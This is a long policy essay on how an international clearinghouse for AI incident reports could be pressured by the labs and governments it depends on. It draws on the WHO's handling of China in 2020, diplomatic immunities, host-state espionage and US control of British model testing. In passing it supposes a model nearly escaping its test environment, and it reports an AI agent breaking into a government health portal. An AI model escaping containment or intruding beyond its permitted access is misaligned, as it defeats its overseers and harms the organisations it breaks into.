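On 14 January the WHO tweeted that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence" that the virus spread between people. At a briefing the same day, it said that limited spread was possible. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020) describes internal documents showing that, in mid-January, top Chinese officials privately expected a pandemic and ordered preparations. China confirmed spread between people on 20 January, the day WHO staff began their first visit to Wuhan.

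Tedros convened a committee of outside experts on 22 January to advise him on whether to declare an international emergency. It split evenly the next day, and several members said they had too little information. The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably already met the criteria on 22 January, so the shortage of data may have delayed the declaration by about a week. Tedros then flew to Beijing, met Xi Jinping on 28 January and declared an emergency on 30 January. In the transcript published by Rev (2020), he called China's speed in sequencing and sharing the genome "very impressive, and beyond words" and said the same of its commitment to transparency, though his staff had spent much of the month complaining about both.

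Xi had agreed to an international mission, but the WHO received final approval for its advance team only on 9 February, 12 days after the meeting. The mission worked in China from 16 to 24 February with a Chinese co-leader. The Independent Panel calls February a "lost month", but mainly blames governments, most of which waited to see what would happen after the WHO issued its highest alert. Tedros's praise may have made that alert seem less urgent, but it doesn't explain why countries with cases of their own did so little for weeks.

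### The case that Beijing had captured Tedros

The WHO's praise for China is the main evidence of capture, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The emergency committee's statement, reproduced by UNFPA, also welcomed China's "commitment to transparency". President Trump repeatedly praised the Chinese response early on, and nobody thinks Beijing had captured him. The recordings suggest that WHO officials praised China in public to get more data from it, and that they sincerely admired its scientists' work on the virus. They also held firm when China wanted to approve information before other countries received it, with Galea saying the WHO could not agree to that.

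This evidence is stronger for the staff's independence than for Tedros's. The published remarks come from Ryan, Van Kerkhove and Galea, and subordinates could easily be exasperated even if their director was captured.

Critics also cite the WHO's handling of a warning from Taiwan. After the United States left the WHO in 2026, the US deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, accused the organisation of ignoring the warning, which Taiwan sent at the end of 2019 (林長岳, 2026, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*). Taiwan's email of 31 December, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, mentions at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia, says that the patients are in isolation and asks for any relevant information. Taiwan later argued that health professionals would have understood from the word "isolated" that the disease might spread between people. That is a fair inference, but the email does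 not say so, and WHO headquarters had already seen the ProMED post that day and told its China office to ask for verification.

Taiwan's exclusion from the WHO is more serious. Taiwan began inspecting flights from Wuhan on 31 December and was well placed to contribute, but it had no seat. It attended the WHO's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, then lost its invitation in 2017 after relations with Beijing worsened. Senior officials avoided the subject. In March 2020 a video call with Bruce Aylward, who had led the February mission, cut out after a Hong Kong journalist asked about Taiwan's membership, and he moved on to China when she called back. This is good evidence of Beijing's power over the organisation. It is weaker evidence about Tedros, because he took office after the invitation lapsed and the members had voted in 1972 to seat Beijing instead of Taipei.

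Tedros's election is the weakest part of the case for Chinese influence. In May 2017 he beat David Nabarro, a British doctor, by 133 votes to 50 in the final round. China reportedly supported him, but so did the African Union, and no single government could have supplied a margin of 83 votes. In 2022 he won a second term unopposed, after France, Germany and other countries nominated him.

### Dependence on whoever holds the data

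Captured leaders put another party's interests first, whereas leaders who depend on a data owner still want what their organisation exists to do but need information that the owner can withhold. Both may make the same public statements. The difference matters most when choosing a remedy, because replacing a captured leader may solve the problem, while a dependent leader's successor will still rely on the same data owner.

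The WHO depended on China's cooperation. It can send experts to a country only with that country's permission, and the Independent Panel found that member states had been reluctant to give it more power. Adam Kamradt-Scott, a global health researcher at the University of Sydney, told the Associated Press that China might have expelled the WHO if it had pushed too hard. The Associated Press concluded that China was technically giving the WHO the minimum the treaty required, but the Congressional Research Service doubts that China did even that, since the treaty also requires timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed information.

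If the praise was meant to get data, it had limited success. The friendly approach may have helped get WHO staff into Wuhan and an international mission into China. But the genome became public because Zhang published it without permission, and detailed patient data took at least two weeks longer. At the end of January, Tedros was still asking Xi to share samples of the virus.

The WHO had also been tougher with China during the SARS outbreak of 2003, when its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticised Beijing for its secrecy and the organisation advised against travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong. China dismissed its health minister that April and became more open. Brundtland had fewer formal powers than Tedros, because the current regulations were adopted two years later, partly in response to SARS. But SARS had already spread to Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada,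 so she could learn about the disease without Beijing's help, whereas in mid-January 2020 nearly all known COVID-19 patients were in China.

Dependence therefore explains why the WHO kept its complaints private, but not why Tedros praised China's transparency. He could have thanked China for locking down Wuhan and said nothing about transparency. Kamradt-Scott thought the evidence clearly showed that Tedros had gone too far and damaged the WHO's credibility. A government that believed Tedros would have trusted the Chinese figures more than his own staff did.

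The Independent Panel did not settle whether the WHO had been captured. It said it did not intend to assign blame, and Tedros had appointed its two chairs. In its proposals, the panel treated dependence as the problem. It wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to visit sites at short notice. It also proposed a longer term for the director-general, which Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* describes as protection against political influence. Member states have since revised the health regulations, but have not given the WHO a right to inspect.

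### The search for the origin

In May 2020 the WHO's members asked it to help identify the source of the virus. China and the WHO agreed on the terms of a joint study that July, and the international experts reached Wuhan in January 2021, a year after the authorities had closed and disinfected the market linked to many early cases. Half of the joint team was Chinese, and both halves had to agree on the report. Chinese officials gave the team information on 174 early patients, about a third of whom were linked to that market, but did not hand over the raw records.

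The report, published in March 2021, did not identify the origin and called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely. Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the international side, told Danish television in August 2021 that his Chinese colleagues had objected to mentioning a laboratory accident at all, and agreed to include it only if the report did not recommend specific studies of it. This is one participant's account, but it shows how much influence a data owner can gain over a report by co-authoring it.

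Tedros rejected part of the report on the day it came out, saying that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory theory needed further investigation. In July he proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan, which China refused. These challenges are the best evidence that Beijing had not captured him. They also fit the theory of dependence, because by 2021 the virus had spread worldwide and the WHO no longer relied on China to track it. American criticism may also have pushed him to make them.

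The WHO then set up an advisory group of 27 experts, which published the *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). The group judged that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the information needed to assess one. The missing material included more than 500 genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and health and safety records from the city's laboratories. The group also found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation of the virus over natural evolution.

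Like China, Germany and the United States withheld some of the information the WHO requested, which included data behind government reports on the virus's origin. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked to be left off the list of authors, and a fourth member resigned two weeks before publication. The report gives no reasons. Afterwards 23 of the original members restated the findings in an article in *Nature*, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted as *COVID's origins*.

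The advisory group had no more power to obtain data than the joint team, but it could list what it had requested and not received, and China did not have to approve the wording. The list shows why the laboratory question remains open. Withholding records does not prove an accident, since a government may hide embarrassing files that have nothing to do with the virus.

### Pressure from Washington

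The United States reacted to China's secrecy by punishing the WHO. President Trump suspended American funding in April 2020 and announced in May that he was cutting ties, which put about $450 million a year at risk. President Biden reversed the decision in 2021, but Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025. It took effect on 22 January 2026.

The official reasons for the US withdrawal from the WHO were partly about capture. In a press release quoted by WIBC's *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO*, the US health department said that the organisation's leaders had "echoed and praised" China's response despite signs of suppressed information. That description is accurate. Washington also complained that no American had ever been director-general, although the country had paid far more than others. This objection seems to be that the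 United States had too little influence, and giving it more would be a strange remedy for an organisation that was supposedly too open to influence.

The size of the American contribution is evidence that money did not decide the WHO's behaviour in 2020. According to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*, the United States paid on average $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions. It was the WHO's biggest donor, yet in January 2020 China's control of the data influenced the WHO more than American money did.

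The US withdrawal has hurt the WHO badly. 林長岳, citing South Korean press and Reuters reports, says that the WHO cut its core budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 percent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and reduced the number of departments at headquarters from 76 to 34. It also lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025. Other donors reduced their contributions too, so the US withdrawal did not cause all of these losses. The United States left between $130 million and $280 million in dues unpaid, depending on the estimate, and The Indian Express' *US officially exits World Health Organization* (2026) reports that the country does not believe it has to pay.

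The United States has also lost out, because it no longer takes part in the WHO's technical groups, apparently including the one that chooses flu vaccine strains. American officials admitted they had not worked out how to replace foreign data that could warn them of a new pandemic.

China has nominated a health official, Song Li, to succeed Tedros. In May 2025 it promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later 林長岳 found no public record of a payment. This doesn't prove that China has defaulted, because the pledge still has years to run. Even if paid in full, it would come to $100 million a year, about a seventh of what the United States used to give. The American departure has made the WHO poorer and removed the government most likely to object to Chinese influence, and China has still not released the missing data.

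### Labs are not states

A clearinghouse would often depend on a single lab for information about an incident, as the WHO depended on China in January 2020. Only the lab would have the logs, and if a reviewer pressed too hard, the next report might be shorter or never arrive. If reporting were voluntary, the clearinghouse would start in a weaker position than the WHO, because China at least had a treaty duty to report within 24 hours.

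Some AI incidents would also be easier to hide than an outbreak. A virus crosses borders, and on 13 January 2020 Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan while the Wuhan authorities were still reporting no new infections. When a model nearly gets out of its test environment and an engineer stops it, nothing is visible outside the lab. The lab can keep quiet for years, and other labs with the same fault will not learn of it until it causes an accident.

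In other ways a clearinghouse would be better off than the WHO. It would have several labs as members, and if one stopped reporting, the others could continue. A lab is subject to courts and regulators, and its employees can resign and talk. It has no sovereign right to keep inspectors out, so its home state could require it by law to report, but could also forbid it to. In China, the National Health Commission gave the order not to publish the genome, and Wuhan's mayor later said the law had barred the city from sharing information without permission from above. A clearinghouse that asks a Chinese lab for details may be negotiating with a ministry.

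A clearinghouse would have less reason to flatter than the WHO did, because its public reports would not usually name the lab. It could also forbid its head to comment on how open any lab or government has been. Every warning could separate what the lab claims from what staff have checked. The WHO's tweet of 14 January attributed its claim to the Chinese authorities but did not say that the WHO lacked the data to judge it.

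The most useful protection would be a second source of information. ProMED, Thailand's doctors and Zhang's team gave the world information that China had not officially released. A clearinghouse could take reports from organizations that a model has broken into, cloud providers that notice odd traffic, and independent researchers. Some of these reports would be wrong, and competitors might send malicious ones, so staff would have to check them before acting. But a reviewer who has a hospital's account of an intrusion can ask the lab a specific question, and the lab cannot hide the incident by refusing to answer.

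## What can a host government do to an organisation on its soil?

A clearinghouse with several sources of information about each incident would still depend on a single government for visas, electricity and the safety of its staff. Treaties forbid a host state from using most of its powers against an international organisation. Hosts have usually kept their police out of UN offices, but they have followed the rules on visas less reliably, and no treaty can make a host admit to secret eavesdropping. The table lists a host's main means of pressure and the usual treaty rules on each.

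| Means | How a host could use it on a clearinghouse | What UN-style rules say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visas | Refuse entry to a delegate or a new analyst, or take months to decide | The host must let them in promptly |
| Residence | Expel staff or let their permits lapse | Staff are exempt from immigration restrictions |
| Arrest | Detain an analyst and ask about a report | Most staff are immune only for official acts |
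| Power and telecoms | Cut the supply or slow the network | The host usually promises normal service |
| Courts and subpoenas | Order the clearinghouse to produce a file for a lawsuit or investigation | The organisation may refuse |
| Covert access | Tap the lines, or recruit a cleaner or an engineer | Forbidden, but hard to detect |
| Funding | Stop paying, or threaten to | Members owe their dues, but voluntary money can stop |

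### The legal barrier

Most of these rules go back to the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the General Assembly adopted in 1946. It exempts the UN from lawsuits and court orders unless the UN waives its immunity. It makes UN premises inviolable, so the host's police may not enter without consent, and protects UN property from search or seizure "wherever located and by whomsoever held". The UN's archives and all other documents it owns or holds are also inviolable. Governments may not censor its official communications, and it may send messages in code.

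The wording on property should cover files on a rented server, but a cloud company that receives a court order might hand them over before anyone notices that the customer is an international organisation.

Staff have weaker protection than files. Most UN staff are immune only for what they say, write and do as part of their job, and only the Secretary-General and a few senior colleagues have the full immunity of diplomats. The two Soviet employees whom the FBI arrested in 1978 could stand trial because buying the US Navy's secrets was not part of their UN work. A host could therefore arrest an analyst on an unrelated charge, such as tax evasion, and question her about her work in custody.

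The 1946 convention applies only to the UN itself, and a second one from 1947 covers agencies such as the World Health Organization. Any other body needs its own treaty. According to UIA's *International Associations Statutes Series* (1988), governments have often used the two conventions as models when inviting a new organisation to settle, especially a small one, which has to negotiate a headquarters agreement with its host. That agreement sets out the organisation's rights and immunities on the host's territory and usually covers practical matters such as visas, utilities and dispute settlement.

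Inviolability protects an organisation's own papers but not the information in them. The London-based International Tin Council, which propped up the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, and its creditors sued. British judges held that a document the council had deliberately passed to an outsider was no longer protected as part of its archives. By the same reasoning, a court could not make a clearinghouse hand over an incident report, but it could order the lab that wrote the report to produce its copy, or another lab to produce a warning it had received from the clearinghouse. Former employees may also disclose documents. In 2005 a former investigator for the UN's inquiry into the Iraq oil-for-food programme gave boxes of the inquiry's documents to a committee of the US Congress that had subpoenaed them. The UN had to go to a federal court to stop him giving more to other committees.

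### Bodies without a treaty

A private foundation or company gets none of this protection by default. Police can search its offices with a warrant, a court can order it to produce its files, and in some countries a secret order can forbid it from telling the people concerned. If a lab sued a rival over an accident, either side could demand the clearinghouse's records, just as it could demand an accountant's.

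Some governments give immunities to private bodies. In 2009 Switzerland granted Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which is a Swiss foundation, privileges similar to those of an international organisation. A government may also be able to withdraw what it has granted. Under a 1945 US law, the president decides by executive order which international organisations receive immunities in the United States, and can limit or revoke them.

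Interpol's history shows how long it can take to fill the gaps. Police officials rather than governments adopted its constitution in 1956, and its legal standing was uncertain for decades. In 1978 France, its host, passed a data protection law that seemed to give a French regulator power over Interpol's files. Interpol objected that the files belonged to the police forces that had sent them. A new headquarters agreement, signed in 1982, made the archives inviolable and set up an independent commission to check the files in the regulator's place. In the United States, President Reagan gave Interpol some immunities in 1983, and President Obama made its archives inviolable in 2009.

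Elsewhere, according to INTERPOL's *Privileges and Immunities*, the organisation relied on agreements negotiated country by country until its members adopted a general one in November 2025. One stated purpose of the new agreement is to protect sensitive information. The agreement came nearly 70 years after Interpol's constitution, even though almost every government wanted the organisation to exist.

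### What happens when a host breaks the rules

An organisation has no police force to enforce its immunities, and it cannot sue a state at the International Court of Justice. Under the 1946 convention the UN can ask the court for an advisory opinion, which both sides must accept as decisive. This has worked at least once. In the 1990s Malaysian companies sued Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the UN on the independence of judges, over remarks in an interview. The court said in 1999 that he was immune and that Malaysia should have told its judges so. A Malaysian court dismissed the last case in 2000, about five years after the interview.

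A small body outside the UN system could not ask for such an opinion without a UN organ's help, so it would rely on the arbitration clause in its headquarters agreement. Arbitration works only if the host takes part. In 1987 the US Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the UN in New York. The UN wanted arbitration, and the International Court of Justice said unanimously that the United States had to agree to it, but the Reagan administration refused. The UN's only effective remedy came from the host's own courts. The mission survived because a federal judge in New York ruled in June 1988 that Congress had not clearly said it meant to override the headquarters agreement. If Congress had said so, the judge would probably have had to apply the newer law.

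Legal opinions protect an organisation much less when the government regards it as an enemy. Israel accuses the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, UNRWA, of employing members of Hamas. In October 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel had to respect the immunities of UN agencies in the occupied Palestinian territory. That December the Israeli parliament passed a law to cut off electricity and water to UNRWA's buildings, and in January 2026 bulldozers began demolishing the agency's compound in East Jerusalem. Israel says the agency has no immunity there. Israel never invited UNRWA as a host normally would, but the case shows that a government in control of the territory can use its utilities and police together against an organisation, and that the court cannot stop it.

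### Visas, permits and arrests

Visa refusals are the most common form of open pressure in New York. The 1947 headquarters agreement bars American authorities from obstructing people travelling to the UN on official business. Congress approved it with a national security proviso, which successive administrations have read as a right to refuse visas. In November 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz denied a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, because of his organisation's links to terrorism. The General Assembly voted 154 to 2 to move its debate to Geneva, and Arafat spoke there on 13 December.

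In August 2025, shortly before the General Assembly's annual meeting, the State Department refused or revoked visas for Mahmoud Abbas, the Palestinian president, and about 80 other officials. The Assembly voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video. The UN has called such refusals illegal for decades, but there is no public record that it has ever taken the United States to arbitration over one. Bringing a case would be awkward because the United States hosts the UN's headquarters and pays about a fifth of its budget.

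In both cases the UN found a way for the speaker to be heard, and a clearinghouse could likewise hold board meetings by video. Losing an analyst would be harder to work around, because people who read sensitive files probably need to do so in a secure room. If a clearinghouse based in the US hired three researchers from Chinese labs and their visas took 14 months, its reviewers would be mostly American for over a year, even though the US had not refused any of the visas.

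Hosts can also remove staff who have already arrived. In September 2021 Ethiopia gave seven senior UN officials 72 hours to leave, accusing them of meddling in its affairs during the war in Tigray. Secretary-General Guterres replied that a state can declare another country's diplomats unwelcome but not UN staff, because they do not represent a country, but the seven left anyway. The African Union and a regional UN headquarters both remained based in Ethiopia.

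The worst recent arrests have been in Yemen, where the Houthi movement controls the capital, Sanaa. The Houthis have detained UN staff in waves since 2021 and accused many of them of spying for the United States and Israel, which the UN denies. One employee of the World Food Programme died in custody in February 2025. That October, the Houthis entered a UN compound in Sanaa, questioned those inside and took phones, computers and servers. By December, the UN counted 69 of its staff in Houthi detention. The UN has moved its senior official in Yemen to Aden, which the recognised government controls, and suspended some of its work in the north.

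The Houthis' conduct is weak evidence of how a country that had competed to host a clearinghouse would behave, because most governments do not recognise them, they are at war and they have little reputation to lose. But nearly all the detained staff were Yemenis. A dozen foreign employees flew out after the October raid, while their Yemeni colleagues had nowhere to go. A hostile host can most easily reach local staff, who fill many of the technical and administrative jobs at any organisation. At a clearinghouse they would include whoever looks after the servers.

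### Listening without entering

Secret access is more tempting for a host than an arrest because it may never be discovered. A host also has advantages over a foreign spy, since the organisation's phone lines run through its territory and the host's citizens clean the offices. *Hacking International Organizations* (Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, 2022) examines whether a host or member state that hacks an organisation breaks its obligations. It argues that immunities written for buildings and paper also protect computer systems and digital files. It also discusses the duty of good faith, which requires members not to undermine an organisation's independence and work, and whether the principle of sovereignty, which restricts what one state may do on another's territory, can help an organisation that has no territory.

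If the host state hacks the clearinghouse, sovereignty offers no protection, because the state is acting on its own soil. The clearinghouse would have to rely on its immunities and the host's duty of good faith. Copying files from its server would be hard to defend under either. The law on interception outside the building is less clear, because the 1946 convention forbids censorship of the UN's messages but does not mention listening to them. The UN considers such listening illegal, as it said after Clare Short's claim about Kofi Annan's phone. A new headquarters agreement could ban it explicitly, though the ban would matter only if someone caught the host.

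A host government can also know that foreign agencies are spying through an organisation on its soil and keep quiet. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the Swiss cipher firm Crypto AG. They had its engineers weaken the machines for most customers, so that the two agencies could read messages in a fraction of the time that proper encryption would have required. More than 100 governments were customers, and many trusted the firm partly because Switzerland was neutral. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the story in February 2020, largely from an internal CIA history.

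That November, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee reported that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that the company belonged to foreign intelligence services and exported weak encryption machines. The Swiss service later benefited from this knowledge. The committee considered the arrangement legal, but criticised the service for not informing the government until 2019. The committee's findings are more credible because it could read the service's files and reached a conclusion that embarrassed its own country.

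No public evidence shows that Switzerland used the weak machines against organisations in Geneva. But it hosted dozens of these organisations, as well as the delegations of governments that had bought the machines, and one of its agencies knew about the flaw for 26 years. A typical headquarters agreement obliges a host to stay out of the archives and protect the building, but not to warn its guests about faulty equipment on sale in the country. A clearinghouse could ask for such a duty, although the host's intelligence service would probably still put its sources first.

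### When the host controls the building

When Russia hosted the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russians ran the laboratory that tested athletes' urine. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had accredited the laboratory and foreign experts checked its work, but the FSB, Russia's security service, used a building next door. According to the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, staff passed bottles at night through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. The FSB had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof caps. Officers replaced the urine of doped athletes with clean urine the athletes had supplied months earlier, and Rodchenkov's team added salt or water to match the original readings. He estimated that they had swapped as many as 100 samples.

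Rodchenkov had taken part in the fraud and then fled to the United States, so his account needed independent evidence. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA, had experts examine the stored bottles. They found scratches inside the caps, and some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 Russian athletes because the evidence against each of them was too weak. Russia has always denied that the state ran the scheme. The physical evidence makes the swapping hard to doubt, but it shows much less about which athletes knew.

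The foreign experts in the Sochi laboratory saw nothing wrong, because the swaps took place at night in a room they had no reason to visit. An international organisation in its own building would be safer than that laboratory, which had no immunity and belonged to the host. But if the host built the server room or supplies the guards, inspecting the records would not show whether someone had altered them at night.

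In January 2019, as a condition of lifting sanctions, Russia let WADA copy years of test results from the Moscow laboratory's database. WADA compared them with a copy that a whistleblower had supplied in 2017 and found that someone had deleted hundreds of suspicious results and planted messages to incriminate Rodchenkov. Without the older copy, WADA might have accepted the database as genuine. A clearinghouse could keep a second copy of its records in another country, or at least a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing fingerprints would reveal tampering without giving the second country anything to read.

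### Stopping the money

Funding is the simplest means of pressure, and the one that immunities restrict least. The closest parallel to a clearinghouse is the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which numbers every publicly known software flaw so that companies and governments can be sure they mean the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run it since 1999 with US government funding. On 15 April 2025 a leaked letter from MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. Security teams around the world feared that new flaws would go unnumbered. Within hours the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract for 11 months.

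The US government was cutting contracts everywhere, and the near-lapse looks like a mistake that officials corrected as soon as people complained. Nothing suggests that they meant to pressure anyone, but the episode showed that a service used worldwide depended on one government office renewing a contract. Members of the CVE board announced a foundation to take over the list, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database within a month. These projects gave users an alternative, but several lists that numbered the same vulnerabilities differently would bring back some of the confusion that the CVE list ended.

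A clearinghouse would be harder to replace, because a rival could not copy its confidential files as anyone can copy a public list. Its host could also influence it without carrying out a threat to withdraw funds. If one government paid 60 percent of the budget, the head would consider that government's reaction before publishing anything that embarrassed it, much as the World Bank's managers considered China's.

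### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a new body that already has a host. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, together with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Another five countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total had reached 38 by mid-August.

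China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. This summary of the agreement does not mention immunities, archives or data handling. The omission may not mean much, since ministries rarely put such clauses in a press release and many organisations settle immunities in a separate treaty. For example, the International Renewable Energy Agency's statute took effect in July 2010 but left immunities to a later agreement. The agency's assembly approved that agreement only in January 2013, and each member then had to accept it separately, according to the text in Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs' *ITS No. 7 of 2018* (2018).

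WAICO is not part of the UN, although António Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN's immunities therefore do not automatically apply to it. Until China makes its archives inviolable by treaty or law, any confidential file it held in Shanghai would fall under ordinary Chinese law. That includes the 2017 intelligence law and the 2021 Data Security Law, which forbids organisations in China to give stored data to foreign courts or police without official approval. A private clearinghouse in the United States would similarly face American subpoenas.

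China, as host, has a prominent role in setting up WAICO. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that cites a Foreign Ministry spokesman, reports that in November China's legislature became the first to ratify the agreement. China is also the depositary, the government that keeps the signed original and records who has joined. The role is mostly clerical, and the United States performs it for the UN Charter. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reports that Moscow has published the agreement and accepted it by decree. It gives 26 November 2026 as the effective date of both the agreement and the decree, so it may have confused the two.

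WAICO does not look like a clearinghouse so far. The Russian site lists tasks such as sharing experience and technology, aligning national strategies, and joint research and teaching. The Chinese spokesman stressed practical help for poorer countries, and Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, quoted by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, sees WAICO as a way for Beijing to turn access to Chinese AI into lasting influence without direct pressure. Ukraine is at war with one of the founding members, and its assessment is a prediction about a body that barely existed at the time. Training programmes do create ties, but that is different from having access to other countries' secrets, which WAICO has not asked for.

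Washington has responded mainly by building its own groups. Pax Silica, launched in December 2025 to secure chip and mineral supplies, had 24 members by late June, and 35 countries have signed a separate American statement on AI. AI Central's newsletter *Tug-of-War* notes that Pax Silica deals with hardware and WAICO with rules and training, so a country could join both without contradiction, though in August only Kazakhstan had. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States was by then drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps.

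In September Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that in the same speech he listed "cybersecurity clearinghouses" among his government's achievements. His objection to a global regulator need not extend to a body that only passes on warnings. China has kept its invitation open, and in November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote that Beijing would welcome the United States as a member of Waico (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*).

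Accepting would mean sending American officials, and perhaps one day American incident reports, to an office in Shanghai. The US government has spent years warning companies about storing data in China, so it is unlikely to accept based on a press release that doesn't mention immunities. China would give up little by publishing a headquarters agreement with inviolable archives and outside arbitration, and the US would have one fewer reason to refuse, though the agreement would not reassure anyone who thinks China would eavesdrop anyway.

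## What can governments do that are not the host?

Even a host that kept every promise could not protect a clearinghouse from other governments. The clearinghouse's labs, cloud provider, banks and software suppliers would mostly be under US or Chinese authority, and either government could reach the clearinghouse through them without entering its premises.

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, analyses this kind of power. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Even with the hub on its territory, the state needs laws and agencies that can make the operator comply. The power can fade, because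 users who feel watched or fear exclusion will look for another network, and how long it lasts depends on how easily they can leave.

Governments would find it hard to stop relying on frontier AI companies, because anyone who wants to examine the strongest American models has to get them from a handful of American companies, as Britain found out in September 2026.

### Britain's access to American models

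Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before their release, under voluntary agreements with the labs. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An unnamed senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

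The security reason was plausible. The day before, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A government that expects new models to find security holes in its networks may want time to fix them first. But that is a better argument for delaying a public release than for withholding a model from an allied government's testers, who had already examined Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April.

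It is less clear how far Anthropic was following the request. The company released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a lab had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that Anthropic had not explained why. Anthropic's announcement said only that a set of US organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to widen the group. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to withhold the model. That may be right, but the model came out three weeks before anyone reported the request, and nobody has said publicly when the White House made it.

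The official's claim about a policy for every model is also hard to reconcile with the institute's account. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Perhaps US agencies had finished with Astra by then, or the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested.

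On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In a speech the next day Narayan said that the institute was evaluating the latest models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The parties said very little on the record, and the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

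| Party | On the September request | On the October reversal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House | An unnamed official explained it to Politico; the press office did not reply to reporters | No immediate comment |
| Anthropic | Declined to comment to Politico | No immediate comment |
| OpenAI | Declined to comment to Bloomberg | No immediate comment |
| British government | An unnamed official confirmed Politico's report; the public statement did not mention a restriction | The minister credited talks with Washington and said testing was under way |

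Anthropic had good reason to take a request seriously. On 12 June the US Commerce Department had barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's two newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government was apparently worried about a technique for getting round the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same software flaws without the technique. The company was defending its own product, although it also says that US government testers rated its safeguards as extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

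Much of this system is formally voluntary. In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the White House had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. In July an official told CNBC that the government did not approve releases, but The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the labs' lists of partners would need explicit government approval. The government's framework for evaluating models is also voluntary. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will see it, so an ally that thinks Washington has broken its own rules would have no text to cite.

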